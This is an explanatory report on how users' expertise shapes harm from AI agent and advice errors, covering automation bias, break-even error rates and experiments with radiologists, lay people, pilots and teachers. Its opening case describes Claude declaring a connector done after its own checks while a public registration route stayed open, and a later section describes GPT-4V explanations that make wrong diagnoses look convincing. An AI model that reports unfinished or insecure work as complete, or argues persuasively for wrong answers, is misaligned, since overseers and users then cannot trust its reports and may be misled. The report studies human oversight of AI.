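# How a supervisor's expertise affects the harm done when AI agents make mistakes

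## What does overseeing an AI agent involve, and how can harm be compared across users?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out a chain of actions with software tools to reach it. It may search the web, edit files, run code, send messages or spend money, whereas a chatbot that only gives advice leaves the acting to a person. Someone who hands a task to an agent sets the goal, may approve some of the steps, and has to catch whatever goes wrong. This is hard for a person who knows the subject and plausibly harder for one who doesn't. Whether the less knowledgeable person ends up worse off depends a good deal on what counts as knowledge and what counts as harm.

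In January 2026 a writer with no technical background began building Tastemaker, an app that turns passages a user admires into a style guide. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code. As she recounts in Every's *I Vibe Coded a Security Risk*, she later wanted other people's AI agents to connect to the app directly. She asked a friend, an experienced software engineer, whether this was dangerous, got sound general advice, and in effect told Claude to build the safe version. Claude built the connector, ran its own checks and described the feature as done. She tested that it connected, then put it live. Later she had a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the code, and it found a registration route open to anyone on the internet. There was no evidence that anyone had reached user data, and she shut the connector down.

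She describes her part in this as "supervising." She could read Claude's visible reasoning, and because the words made sense to her, she thought she understood the work. Her one test checked that an agent could connect, as she wanted. It did not occur to her to test whether a stranger could connect too, which an engineer reviewing a login system would probably try early on.

People often ask AI for help outside their own line of work. In *Work at the Frontier*, a study for OpenAI, Chin and Richmond (2026) classified a random sample of more than 800,000 work messages from US ChatGPT users and found that 16.8 percent concerned tasks that historically belong to an occupation other than the user's. Excluding generic work such as writing emails, the share was 43.5 percent. These are chat messages, not agent runs, and a job title is a loose guide to skill (some designers code well), so the figures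 give only a rough sense of how often people use agents for work outside their expertise.

### Delegation and oversight

Delegating a task involves transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting off work, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). This raises the question of who answers for the outcome. The writer gave Claude the authority to change her app, but if strangers had taken her users' data, those users would have held her responsible.

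The overseer is the person who delegates the task and must then notice and correct the agent's errors. With consumer and office agents, this is usually the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding as human oversight. It points out that agents ask their users for approval as they run, so the same person has to pursue a goal and check the agent's methods at the same time. Oversight was simpler with older systems, which produced a single output to accept or reject, such as a risk score or a diagnosis. An agent produces a long stream of intermediate steps, faster than most people can read them, and some of these steps, such as deleting a file or making a payment, are hard or impossible to reverse.

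Oversight can also begin before the agent does anything. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) configured agents to prevent mistakes they expected, and revised the agent's plan with it before execution. They also watched the agent run and reviewed the result. Most of the early work draws on knowledge of the subject, because a person has to know which mistakes are likely in order to forbid them.

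An agent's permissions are the actions it can take without asking. Gating means making access to an agent, or to some of its permissions, depend on a condition such as the user's demonstrated competence.

A person can appear to oversee an agent well and still miss its mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent, separates perceived oversight (roughly, how well people think they are checking), behavioral oversight (what checks they carry out) and effective oversight (whether those checks catch the defect). Participants were often confident while missing defects that gave no visible sign. The Tastemaker writer would have scored well on perceived oversight, earned some credit for behavioral oversight, and earned none for effective oversight.

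Checking ability is how likely a person is to detect an AI error for a given amount of checking effort. Ability and effort don't always go together. An expert who glances at the output for two seconds may catch fewer errors than a diligent novice, and a novice who spends an afternoon on code they can't read may catch none.

### Automation bias

Over-reliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is a narrower idea from research on pilots in automated cockpits. It means following a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning, when other available evidence shows the machine is wrong.

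Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, calls commission and omission. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist says to. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine did not flag. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan. The paper also distinguishes a weak form of the bias, where the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, where the person sees it and defers to the machine anyway.

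Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person neglected available evidence against the automation. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing on the instruments contradicts it makes the same mistake as a biased pilot but shows no bias. In the Tastemaker case, the open route was there in the code, but the writer could not have recognized it by reading the code, so in any practical sense she had no contrary evidence to neglect. An engineer who approved the same code without checking it carefully would have had that evidence. This suggests that some of the harm novices suffer comes from over-reliance that is not automation bias, and that a remedy aimed at the bias, such as a prompt to look again, could help the engineer but do little for the writer.

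### Five things that studies call expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject of the task itself. "Novice" and "expert" are always relative to the task, so a fine cardiologist is a novice at tax law. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, define it this way: they gave 20 professionals the same data-science assignment and judged each person's expertise against that assignment, measuring skill at using AI and experience with the tool separately. Many other studies use the word for something that only correlates with domain expertise:

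- Years of practice. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes, the comparison is between inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists. Years usually bring skill. They can also bring long exposure to machines that were nearly always right.
- Credentials. de Vries, Franke and Schrills, in *Can Less Be More*, compared 11 physicians and pediatricians with 10 medical students on forearm fractures in children. They chose the task partly because practitioners without the right specialization often end up doing it, which is a reminder that a medical license does not guarantee skill at this particular thing.
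- Self-rated expertise. The "experts" of Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, are people who rated their own financial expertise highly. Wolczynski and colleagues are explicit that the label implies no credential.
- Tool experience, meaning how much someone has used a given AI system. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, observe that research on AI-assisted decisions has largely sorted users by their familiarity with AI technology in general, which is close to this and says nothing about the task.

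Treating domain skill and confidence as the same thing can make consistent findings look contradictory. Whether a person follows wrong advice depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad and on how willing they are to take advice at all. Domain skill should mostly improve their ability to judge advice, while confidence mostly changes their willingness to take it. Wolczynski and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, call people's sense of their own competence the main reason they decline to defer. A confident person with no special skill will therefore reject more advice, both wrong and right. Such people look well protected in an experiment that shows them only wrong advice and stubborn in one that shows them only right advice, but neither experiment tests whether they can spot an error.

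Experience with a tool could make supervisors less or more likely to catch its mistakes, since a long run of good results builds trust while a few memorable failures teach them where to look. Measuring expertise in years of practice combines all of this into one number. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether "experts" resist a machine's mistakes and both be right about the people they tested.

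Definitions probably don't explain all of the conflict. Ma and colleagues group earlier studies by whether AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, widens it, or slows experts down or makes their work worse. These studies also differ in their tasks and in what they measured. Small samples are another problem. De Vries and colleagues found no significant difference in how a change in the level of automation affected their two groups, but with 21 participants, they could have detected only a very large difference.

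### Measuring the harm from wrong advice

When an AI gives advice, a fair comparison needs three accuracy figures for each group of users: accuracy without AI (*u*), accuracy when the AI is right (*r*), and accuracy when the AI is wrong (*w*). The gain from right advice is G = r − u, and the loss from wrong advice is L = u − w.

If the AI errs on a fraction *e* of cases, a group using it gets (1 − e)r + ew of its answers right. Subtracting *u* gives the net effect of having the AI:

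net effect = (1 − e)G − eL

This is zero when e = G/(G + L), the break-even error rate. If the AI errs more often than that, the group would do better without it.

An invented example illustrates why these quantities should be kept separate. Suppose novices score 50 percent alone, 85 percent with right advice and 25 percent with wrong advice, while experts score 85, 92 and 70. Each AI error hurts novices more, since they lose 25 points from wrong advice and experts lose 15. But novices also gain 35 points from right advice, while experts gain only 7. The break-even error rate is therefore 58 percent for novices and 32 percent for experts. If the AI errs on 40 percent of cases, experts would do slightly better without it, while novices still score 11 points higher with it. Yet novices using the AI still give far more wrong answers than experts using it (39 percent against about 17). An argument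 about novices and AI can easily confuse three different questions: who loses more per AI error, who is worse off for using the AI, and who ends up wrong more often.

Skitka's report provides real data for the same calculation, though only for undergraduates using a simple automated monitor. Eighty students worked through simulated flights with 100 events that required a response. Some had a monitor that announced events and recommended responses, and the others did not. The monitor was right on 88 events, failed to announce six, and was wrong on the other six. On the 88 events, students with the monitor averaged 83.03 correct responses and students without it averaged 71.85, a gain of about 13 percentage points. On the six unannounced events, students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44, and those without it missed 0.18.

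Students averaged 88.67 correct out of 100 events with the monitor and 83.68 without it. Subtracting their scores on the 88 events where the monitor worked leaves 5.64 correct out of 12 with it and 11.83 without it, so having the monitor lowered accuracy by about 52 percentage points on the events where it failed. The monitor would do more harm than good if its error rate were above roughly 20 percent. Its error rate was 12 percent, so it helped overall, even though the students who had it did badly when it failed.

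The 20 percent break-even rate is a rough estimate, and the true rate is probably somewhat higher because two features of the study make the unaided students look better on the bad events. Skitka counted any response to the silent events as a catch, a more lenient rule than on the other 88, and students with no monitor could not make the mistake of obeying one.

Comparing groups this way can mislead in two ways. First, people with low unaided accuracy have little accuracy to lose. Someone who scores 20 percent alone can drop by 20 points at most, while someone who scores 90 percent can drop by 90, so a small L among novices may only mean that they scored poorly to begin with. It helps to report *w* alongside L, and also L as a share of *u*. Second, the same people can have high overall accuracy when they use the AI, since, as Gomez and colleagues note, users who blindly follow a sufficiently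 accurate AI will score well on a task they can't do. Their score then measures the AI's accuracy and doesn't show how they perform when the AI is wrong.

The other problem is that the cases an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. Suppose a group scores 80 percent alone across all cases, but 40 percent with the AI's advice on the cases where the AI errs. If the group would have scored only 50 percent on those cases without help, wrong advice accounts for 10 points of the 40-point difference and the difficulty of the cases for the other 30. The gain from right advice can likewise be overstated, because the cases an AI gets right may be easy ones. Measuring *u* separately on both sets of cases, using the same cases with and without the AI, avoids both errors.

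Experimenters can also choose where the errors fall. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients with correct decision support, incorrect support and no support, the three conditions the formula needs. Planted errors give a clean estimate but are somewhat less realistic. If an AI's real errors cluster on cases that experts also find hard, an experiment with errors scattered at random will overstate how much expertise helps in practice.

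### Measuring the harm from agents

The advice formula assumes that everyone faces the same questions and that one wrong answer is about as bad as another. Neither holds for agents. People choose which tasks to hand over, and an agent's mistake may be a clumsy sentence or an emptied database. A more useful measure is the expected harm per task, which is a product of four factors:

expected harm = chance of delegating × chance the agent errs × chance the error goes uncaught × severity of the error

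Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it. The error rate is the rate on the tasks this person delegates, and the severity is that of the errors this person fails to catch. Those errors may well be worse than the average error if the dangerous ones are also hard to notice.

Expertise can affect all four. Novices may delegate more because they can't do the work themselves, and Ma and colleagues did see more delegation among the novices in their study. But experts might also delegate more because they trust themselves to check the results. An expert can lower the agent's error rate by making a precise request and correcting its plan, but can raise it again by giving the agent harder problems. Domain expertise should improve the chance of catching an error, at least if the expert checks the work. That chance also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability,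 the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome, as a property of tasks rather than people.

Of the factors that determine harm, severity is the one that expertise is most likely to make worse. It depends on two other task properties listed by Tomašev and colleagues, criticality (how bad the consequences of failure are) and reversibility (how far the effects can be undone). Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. Experts tend to work on systems that matter and may give their agents access to them, so an expert's uncaught error can damage a company's live database, while a novice's affects a hobby project. This is only a tendency, because hobby projects can also have real users, as Tastemaker did.

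The measure leaves out the value of the work the agent gets right and the time the overseer spends checking. It also has no built-in comparison with doing the task unaided, while the advice formula includes this comparison through *u*. If the person could have done the task alone, the natural comparison is with the errors they would have made themselves. For the Tastemaker connector, the realistic alternative was to have no connector, and therefore no open route.

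Here is an invented example in which the factors have opposing effects on harm. A novice and an expert each delegate 100 tasks, so the chance of delegating does not affect the comparison.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent errs | 10 | 8 |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 60% |
| Uncaught errors | 8 | 3.2 |
| Cost of each uncaught error | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Total harm | 8 units | 9.6 units |

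The expert oversees the agent better. The agent makes fewer errors under the expert's direction, and the expert catches three times the share of errors, so well under half as many get through. The total harm is still a fifth higher because the expert's agent has wider permissions, and each uncaught error does three times as much harm. The two totals would be equal if an uncaught expert error did 2.5 units of harm instead of 3, or if the expert caught two thirds of the errors instead of 60 percent, so modest changes in the assumptions reverse the ranking.

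These totals don't show that the novice is the safer overseer, because the two users have different permissions. The expert's total would fall to 3.2 units with the novice's narrow permissions, and the novice's total would rise to 24 with the expert's.

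## Are beginners misled more often than experienced professionals when AI advice is wrong?

Beginners are probably misled more often. When researchers gave the same wrong advice to people with more and less experience of a task, the less experienced group ended up wrong more often or changed its answers more. The size of the difference is much less certain, because estimates range from about 5 to about 40 percentage points, come mostly from small samples, and don't all measure the same thing. The best-known version of the claim, that wrong advice misleads lay people while physicians resist it, comes from a study in which the two groups did different tasks.

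The experiments in this section all use medical images. These usually have a known correct reading, and researchers can choose which cases the AI gets wrong.

### Mammograms without a baseline

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

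| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The last column is the difference between accuracy with right advice (*r*) and accuracy with wrong advice (*w*), so it combines the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice. The two can't be separated without unaided accuracy (*u*), which the experiment didn't measure because all 50 images came with a suggestion.

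Which group lost more from wrong advice depends on how well each would have scored alone. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 65 percent and the very experienced ones 75 percent. Wrong advice then lowered the first group's score by about 45 points and the second's by about 30. But if they would have scored 50 and 80 percent, the losses are about 30 and 35 points, slightly larger for the experts. Both pairs of guesses fit the published figures. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others, which would widen the difference in scores between the two sets of images for every group.

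In the experiment, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when given the same 12 images with the same wrong suggestions. Moderately experienced radiologists did only 5 percentage points better than the inexperienced group, so most of the advantage appeared only at the highest level of experience.

These results may not fully apply to clinical practice. The suggestions were wrong on 30 percent of the test images, a much higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The frequent errors might have taught some radiologists to distrust the tool, while the lack of consequences might have made others careless.

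### Two small studies with a baseline

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing baseline by testing the same readers with and without AI. Nine readers each checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of a brain artery), once with commercial detection software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. On ten of the scans, the software had raised at least one false alarm, for example by marking a normal loop in a vessel as an aneurysm.

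For each false alarm, Kim and colleagues compared how the same reader rated the same stretch of artery with and without the software's mark. Without the mark, the residents rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 readings, the radiologists in 18 and the neuroradiologists in 19. With it, the count fell to 7 for the residents and 14 for the radiologists, and stayed at 19 for the neuroradiologists. The residents were as sure as the neuroradiologists without the mark, so a difference in unaided accuracy can't explain why their ratings changed so much more.

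The residents' doubts also led them to recommend more follow-up MRIs. They recommended one for 21 of the 30 false alarms with the software, compared with 9 without it. The neuroradiologists recommended one for 6 with the software and 8 without it. Haste probably doesn't explain the difference, because all three groups read faster with the software, by 28, 19 and 23 percent.

But each group had only three people. The 30 readings come from three readers who each judged ten false alarms, so one very suggestible resident could account for much of the shift. A move from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" also counts as a change here, although the reader still gave the right answer. On the stricter measure of whether readers correctly cleared a patient, the residents' score fell from 81 to 66 percent, which is not statistically significant.

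The residents also gained the most from the software. They found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the neuroradiologists went from 94 to 97 percent. These figures probably overstate the software's benefit somewhat. Kim and colleagues chose half the scans because the software had correctly found an aneurysm in them, and they did not test what happens when it misses one.

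A larger study, with a much weaker AI, found a smaller gap. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones online. Each participant received three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a pool of 21, and said whether each showed anything wrong. They answered first without AI feedback, again after seeing a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and again after seeing its verdict and confidence level. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations and wrong on nine.

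On those nine, the students' accuracy fell 9.6 points, from 59.0 to 49.4 percent, and the qualified radiographers' fell 4.3 points, from 68.6 to 64.3 percent. Differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant, and the final scores rest on just 53 decisions by students and 39 by qualified radiographers. Rainey and colleagues averaged across examinations. Pooling the individual decisions instead gives falls of about 6.4 and 4.1 points, which cuts the difference between the two falls from 5.3 points to 2.3.

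Another problem with the baseline is that participants gave their unaided answers on single images but their final answers on whole examinations, after seeing every view. The extra views probably helped them, so the study may understate the damage from wrong advice and overstate the gain from right advice in both groups.

There is stronger evidence that students changed their minds more often. They reported that the AI's verdict had changed their diagnosis 32.7 percent of the time, against 19.3 percent for qualified radiographers, a significant difference. Yet the students gained no more than the radiographers from correct advice (13.0 points against 14.7). This seems to be more because students were less able to tell good advice from bad than because they were more willing to take advice, but the samples are too small to be confident of this.

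The same figures imply that students would break even with the AI if it were wrong on about 58 percent of examinations, and qualified radiographers if it were wrong on about 77 percent. This AI was wrong on 43 percent, so both groups did better with it than without it.

The two studies' results may differ partly because of their instructions. Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the software's marks before the scan, while Rainey and colleagues had participants commit to an answer first.

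### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, reports the largest experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The main results for lay people are the same in the preprint and in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published paper by Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department at Columbia University.

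In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two, an error rate of 16.7 percent, which is close to the roughly 15 percent that the same model got wrong in testing. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four ways of presenting its prediction:

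- a bare prediction with the model's confidence
- a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction
- similar photographs carrying the same label as the prediction
- a short written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process both images and text

In half the design, people judged first and then saw the AI's prediction, while in the other half they saw it from the start. The gains and losses below compare people's answers before and after they saw the prediction, which provides the unaided baseline that the mammography experiment lacked. The break-even rates and expected net gains follow from G, L and the AI's error rate.

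| Presentation | Gain when AI right (G) | Loss when AI wrong (L) | Break-even error rate | Net gain expected at 16.7% errors | Net gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 8.6 | 14.6 | 37% | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Heat map | 9.5 | 15.3 | 38% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Similar images | 10.9 | 17.0 | 39% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Written explanation | 13.4 | 21.1 | 39% | 7.7 | 7.7 |

For written explanations, the calculation is 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or 11.2 − 3.5. The formula reproduces all four reported results to within about a tenth of a point.

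One wrong prediction with a written explanation cancels the benefit of about 1.6 right ones. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, makes the same point in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. She adds that lay people benefited overall because the team had trained a very good model. If the model had been wrong on half of the images, they would have done better without it.

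Written explanations increased the gain and the loss by similar proportions, which is why the break-even rate hardly moves. If the explanations had helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, the gain would have risen and the loss would have fallen. What seems to have happened is that people followed the AI more, whichever way it pointed. (Neither the larger gain nor the larger loss is statistically significant alone when compared with the bare prediction. The combined widening of the gap between them is, at p of about 0.03.)

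People are more accurate on average with written explanations than with bare predictions when the AI's error rate is below about 42 percent. Above that rate, they do better with no AI. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose written explanations whenever they used AI at all, even though these explanations do the most damage each time the AI is wrong.

Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than making an unnecessary appointment. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the AI mostly prevented false alarms. A break-even rate calculated from harm could therefore be far from 39 percent.

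A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and Xu and colleagues then asked GPT-4V to explain the classifier's label, whether or not it was correct. In one case the classifier labeled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. The explanations rarely described features that weren't there, but they tended to present ambiguous features as if they clearly met the textbook criteria. This is hard for a lay person to catch, because looking at the picture again seems to confirm the text.

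The quality of the written explanations made little difference to how persuasive they were. When the AI was right, lay people gained about 11 points more from written explanations that dermatologists had rated poor than from similarly rated heat maps. This helped them only because the underlying prediction was correct. The experiment dates from 2024, and a newer model that makes its own diagnosis might be less likely to produce arguments for a wrong one, though its arguments might also be more persuasive.

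### Low skill and deference

Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they misjudged every image that the AI misjudged. Before seeing any AI advice, deferential lay people scored 65.8 percent and other lay people scored 72.5 percent. With the AI, the two groups had similar overall accuracy. Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

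That is plausible, but the 6.7-point difference probably overstates the connection between low skill and following the AI. Under the definition used, someone who would have misjudged both images anyway counts as deferential without having followed the AI. Those two images also make up a sixth of the unaided score, so misjudging them lowers that score.

### Were the physicians resilient?

The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, and the AI was right about 79 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, and no change was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient, relying on their own training when the AI was wrong.

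The physicians' accuracy could not have fallen far, because it was very low without the AI. Their first choice was correct only 11.5 percent of the time, and the correct diagnosis was among their three choices only 16.1 percent of the time. Even if they had copied every wrong prediction, their first-choice accuracy could have fallen by only about 11.5 points. Lay people started near 70 percent, so their accuracy could fall much further. With written explanations, they lost 21 points, or about 30 percent of their unaided accuracy. If the physicians' largest change was in fact a loss, they lost 2 points, or about 18 percent of theirs. The groups still differ by this measure, but much less than they do in points.

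The scoring also misses cases where a physician is misled from one wrong diagnosis to another, because replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's doesn't lower their score. Nearly nine in ten of the physicians' unaided first choices were wrong, so there was little room for the AI to lower their scores. Lay people choosing between two answers lose a point whenever they switch from the right one to the AI's wrong one. How often the physicians adopted the AI's particular wrong diagnosis would better show whether they resisted it.

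They certainly used the AI's advice. With it, their first-choice accuracy nearly tripled to 33 percent, and the correct diagnosis was among their three choices about 60 percent of the time. They may have adopted the right suggestions and recognized the wrong ones, or they may have adopted both at similar rates while the scores counted only the right ones.

The finding also rests on few data points. If Xu and colleagues divided the physicians evenly among the eight combinations of presentation and order, about 19 physicians per presentation gave an unaided answer first. Each saw two or three wrong predictions, for a total of roughly 48 answers per presentation, and only five or six of those would have been correct without the AI. A real loss could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

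The physicians' result can support few conclusions. Their loss was near zero, so the break-even formula gives a rate close to 100 percent, which would mean that almost no AI could be bad enough to harm them. That is roughly true of anyone who is already wrong nearly all the time. The physicians weren't really experts at this task, since they had a general medical credential and the task called for dermatology.

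The confidence results are somewhat better evidence that physicians used the explanations differently from lay people. With written explanations, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI), and this benefit held when the AI was wrong. For lay people facing wrong predictions, written explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy. Written explanations also improved physicians' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points against 25.8 for a bare prediction, although that difference was not significant. In Columbia DBMI's account, Xu suggests that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence. The confidence results fit this, but they don't show that physicians caught the AI's errors.

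### Medical students on the physicians' task

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. This comparison is better because both groups saw the same kinds of cases, used the same AI and were scored the same way. A difference between the groups therefore can't be due to one choosing between two answers while the other had to name a disease.

Students were more often deferential than physicians. After adjusting for age, self-reported knowledge of skin disease and other factors, the gap was 6.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). People who rated themselves less knowledgeable about skin disease were also more often deferential, by 7.3 points. So were people who did worse on a three-question reasoning test, which suggests that medical experience isn't the only factor.

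The definition of deference is a bigger problem here than it was with lay people. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and was right 11.5 percent of the time, would have about a three-in-four chance of missing every case the AI got wrong and so being counted as deferential. Students might be right 8 percent of the time without help, an invented but plausible figure for people with less training. In that case, even if nobody in either group looked at the AI, the share counted as deferential would be about 7 points higher among students, which is roughly the gap that Xu and colleagues found.

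The students may well have followed wrong advice more. Xu and colleagues also compared changes in accuracy, and report that students relied on the AI more whether it was right or wrong. But the deference figure doesn't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. Columbia DBMI makes a stronger claim, that resilience scales directly with clinical experience. The preprint's analysis doesn't show a steady trend, however. Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16 points less likely to be deferential, but those with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely, and that last estimate is very imprecise.

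### Seeing the AI's answer first

Whether people form their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's prediction could matter for both novices and experts, because people who have already chosen an answer can compare the prediction with it. Among lay people, showing the prediction first raised the share of participants who deferred to the AI by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, when the prediction came with a written explanation. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resilience.

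Neither increase was statistically significant in the preprint after adjustment for other factors. With about 19 physicians in each condition, a 19-point difference is three or four people. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people and physicians alike. The direction of the effect is plausible. If the effect is real, the 21-point loss among lay people may understate the loss in ordinary use, since people often ask an AI before they have formed a view.

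### The size of the gap

The comparisons within a single task all point the same way, which is some evidence that beginners are misled more often. They measure different outcomes, so they can't be averaged into one figure.

| Study | Groups compared | Outcome when the AI was wrong | Less experienced | More experienced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion* | Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists (27 in all, including a middle group) | Accuracy, with no unaided baseline | 19.8% | 45.5% | 25.7 points |
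| Kim and colleagues | 3 residents and 3 neuroradiologists | Fall in "certainly not present" ratings | 40 points | 0 points | 40 points |
| Rainey and colleagues | 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers | Fall in accuracy | 9.6 points | 4.3 points | 5.3 points (2.3 if decisions are pooled) |
| Xu and colleagues, same task | 320 medical students and 153 physicians | Share wrong on every case the AI got wrong | Higher | Lower | 6.7 points after adjustment |
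| Xu and colleagues, different tasks | 623 lay people and 153 physicians | Change in accuracy | Fall of 14.6 to 21.1 points | About 2 points at most | Not comparable |

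## When does expertise fail to protect?

Experts follow wrong advice less often than beginners, but they still follow much of it. In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Experts also reject correct advice, in some studies more often than beginners do. And people can lose the skill they need to check a machine's work if the machine does that work for long enough.

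### Experts who follow wrong advice

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 1992 simulator study of pilots, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount. One engine was on fire, and an automated checklist told the pilots to shut down the other one. Three quarters of them did, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Trained pilots can read those instruments, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the mistake.

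The claim that experience can make things worse goes back to *Automation bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, some of the same researchers. Pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights that gave them chances to make errors of omission and commission. Jovchevski and colleagues cite it as finding that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. All the pilots were professionals, so this doesn't show that a novice would have done better.

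The finding makes sense because catching an unannounced problem takes more vigilance than knowledge. Any of these pilots could have read an altimeter, but they had to check it unprompted, and a pilot with thousands of hours on automation that nearly always worked has had more time to lose that habit. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment did not significantly affect their performance, but those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

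Knowing that a machine is fallible doesn't seem to be enough protection either. The students in Skitka's flight task knew that the monitor could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. They underestimated the monitor's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were. They still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

In a more recent simulator study, expertise helped pilots doubt an unreliable GPS, but apparently not their own first diagnosis of the problem. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), pilots faced false satellite signals that made their GPS unreliable. Novices often kept trusting the GPS despite visible inconsistencies, while experts were more cautious and more likely to radio for help when unsure. But pilots at every level first assumed that an instrument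 had failed, and then tended to look for information that supported this. The researchers found no difference in this confirmation bias between expertise levels (p = 0.92).

#### The Greek teachers

The largest recent experiment on professionals tested 1,339 schoolteachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. About half read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the rest read that an AI system had. The proposed grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers also saw a list of which answers were correct, so they didn't have to find the mistakes themselves.

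Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap," the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points. With harsh proposals, the average gap was about 1.39 points when the proposal was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labeled as an AI's, a difference of about 14 percent. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and location, the difference was 0.30 points, which gives the published figure of 22 percent.

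With the lenient proposal of a 5, teachers' final grades were 1.93 points from the fair grade under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that is not statistically significant. Teachers showed no extra deference to the AI, but they corrected the lenient error poorly under either label, ending up further from the fair grade than in the harsh version. The estimate is also imprecise enough that the AI label could have had as large an effect as it did with harsh grades, although a test combining both versions found that the label's effect differed between them.

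Teachers could work out the fair grade with simple arithmetic, so the experiment mostly measured their willingness to overrule a proposed grade rather than their ability to spot an error. Because it included no untrained graders and no condition without a proposed grade, it can't show whether teachers resist wrong grades better than novices would, or how much the proposals reduced their accuracy.

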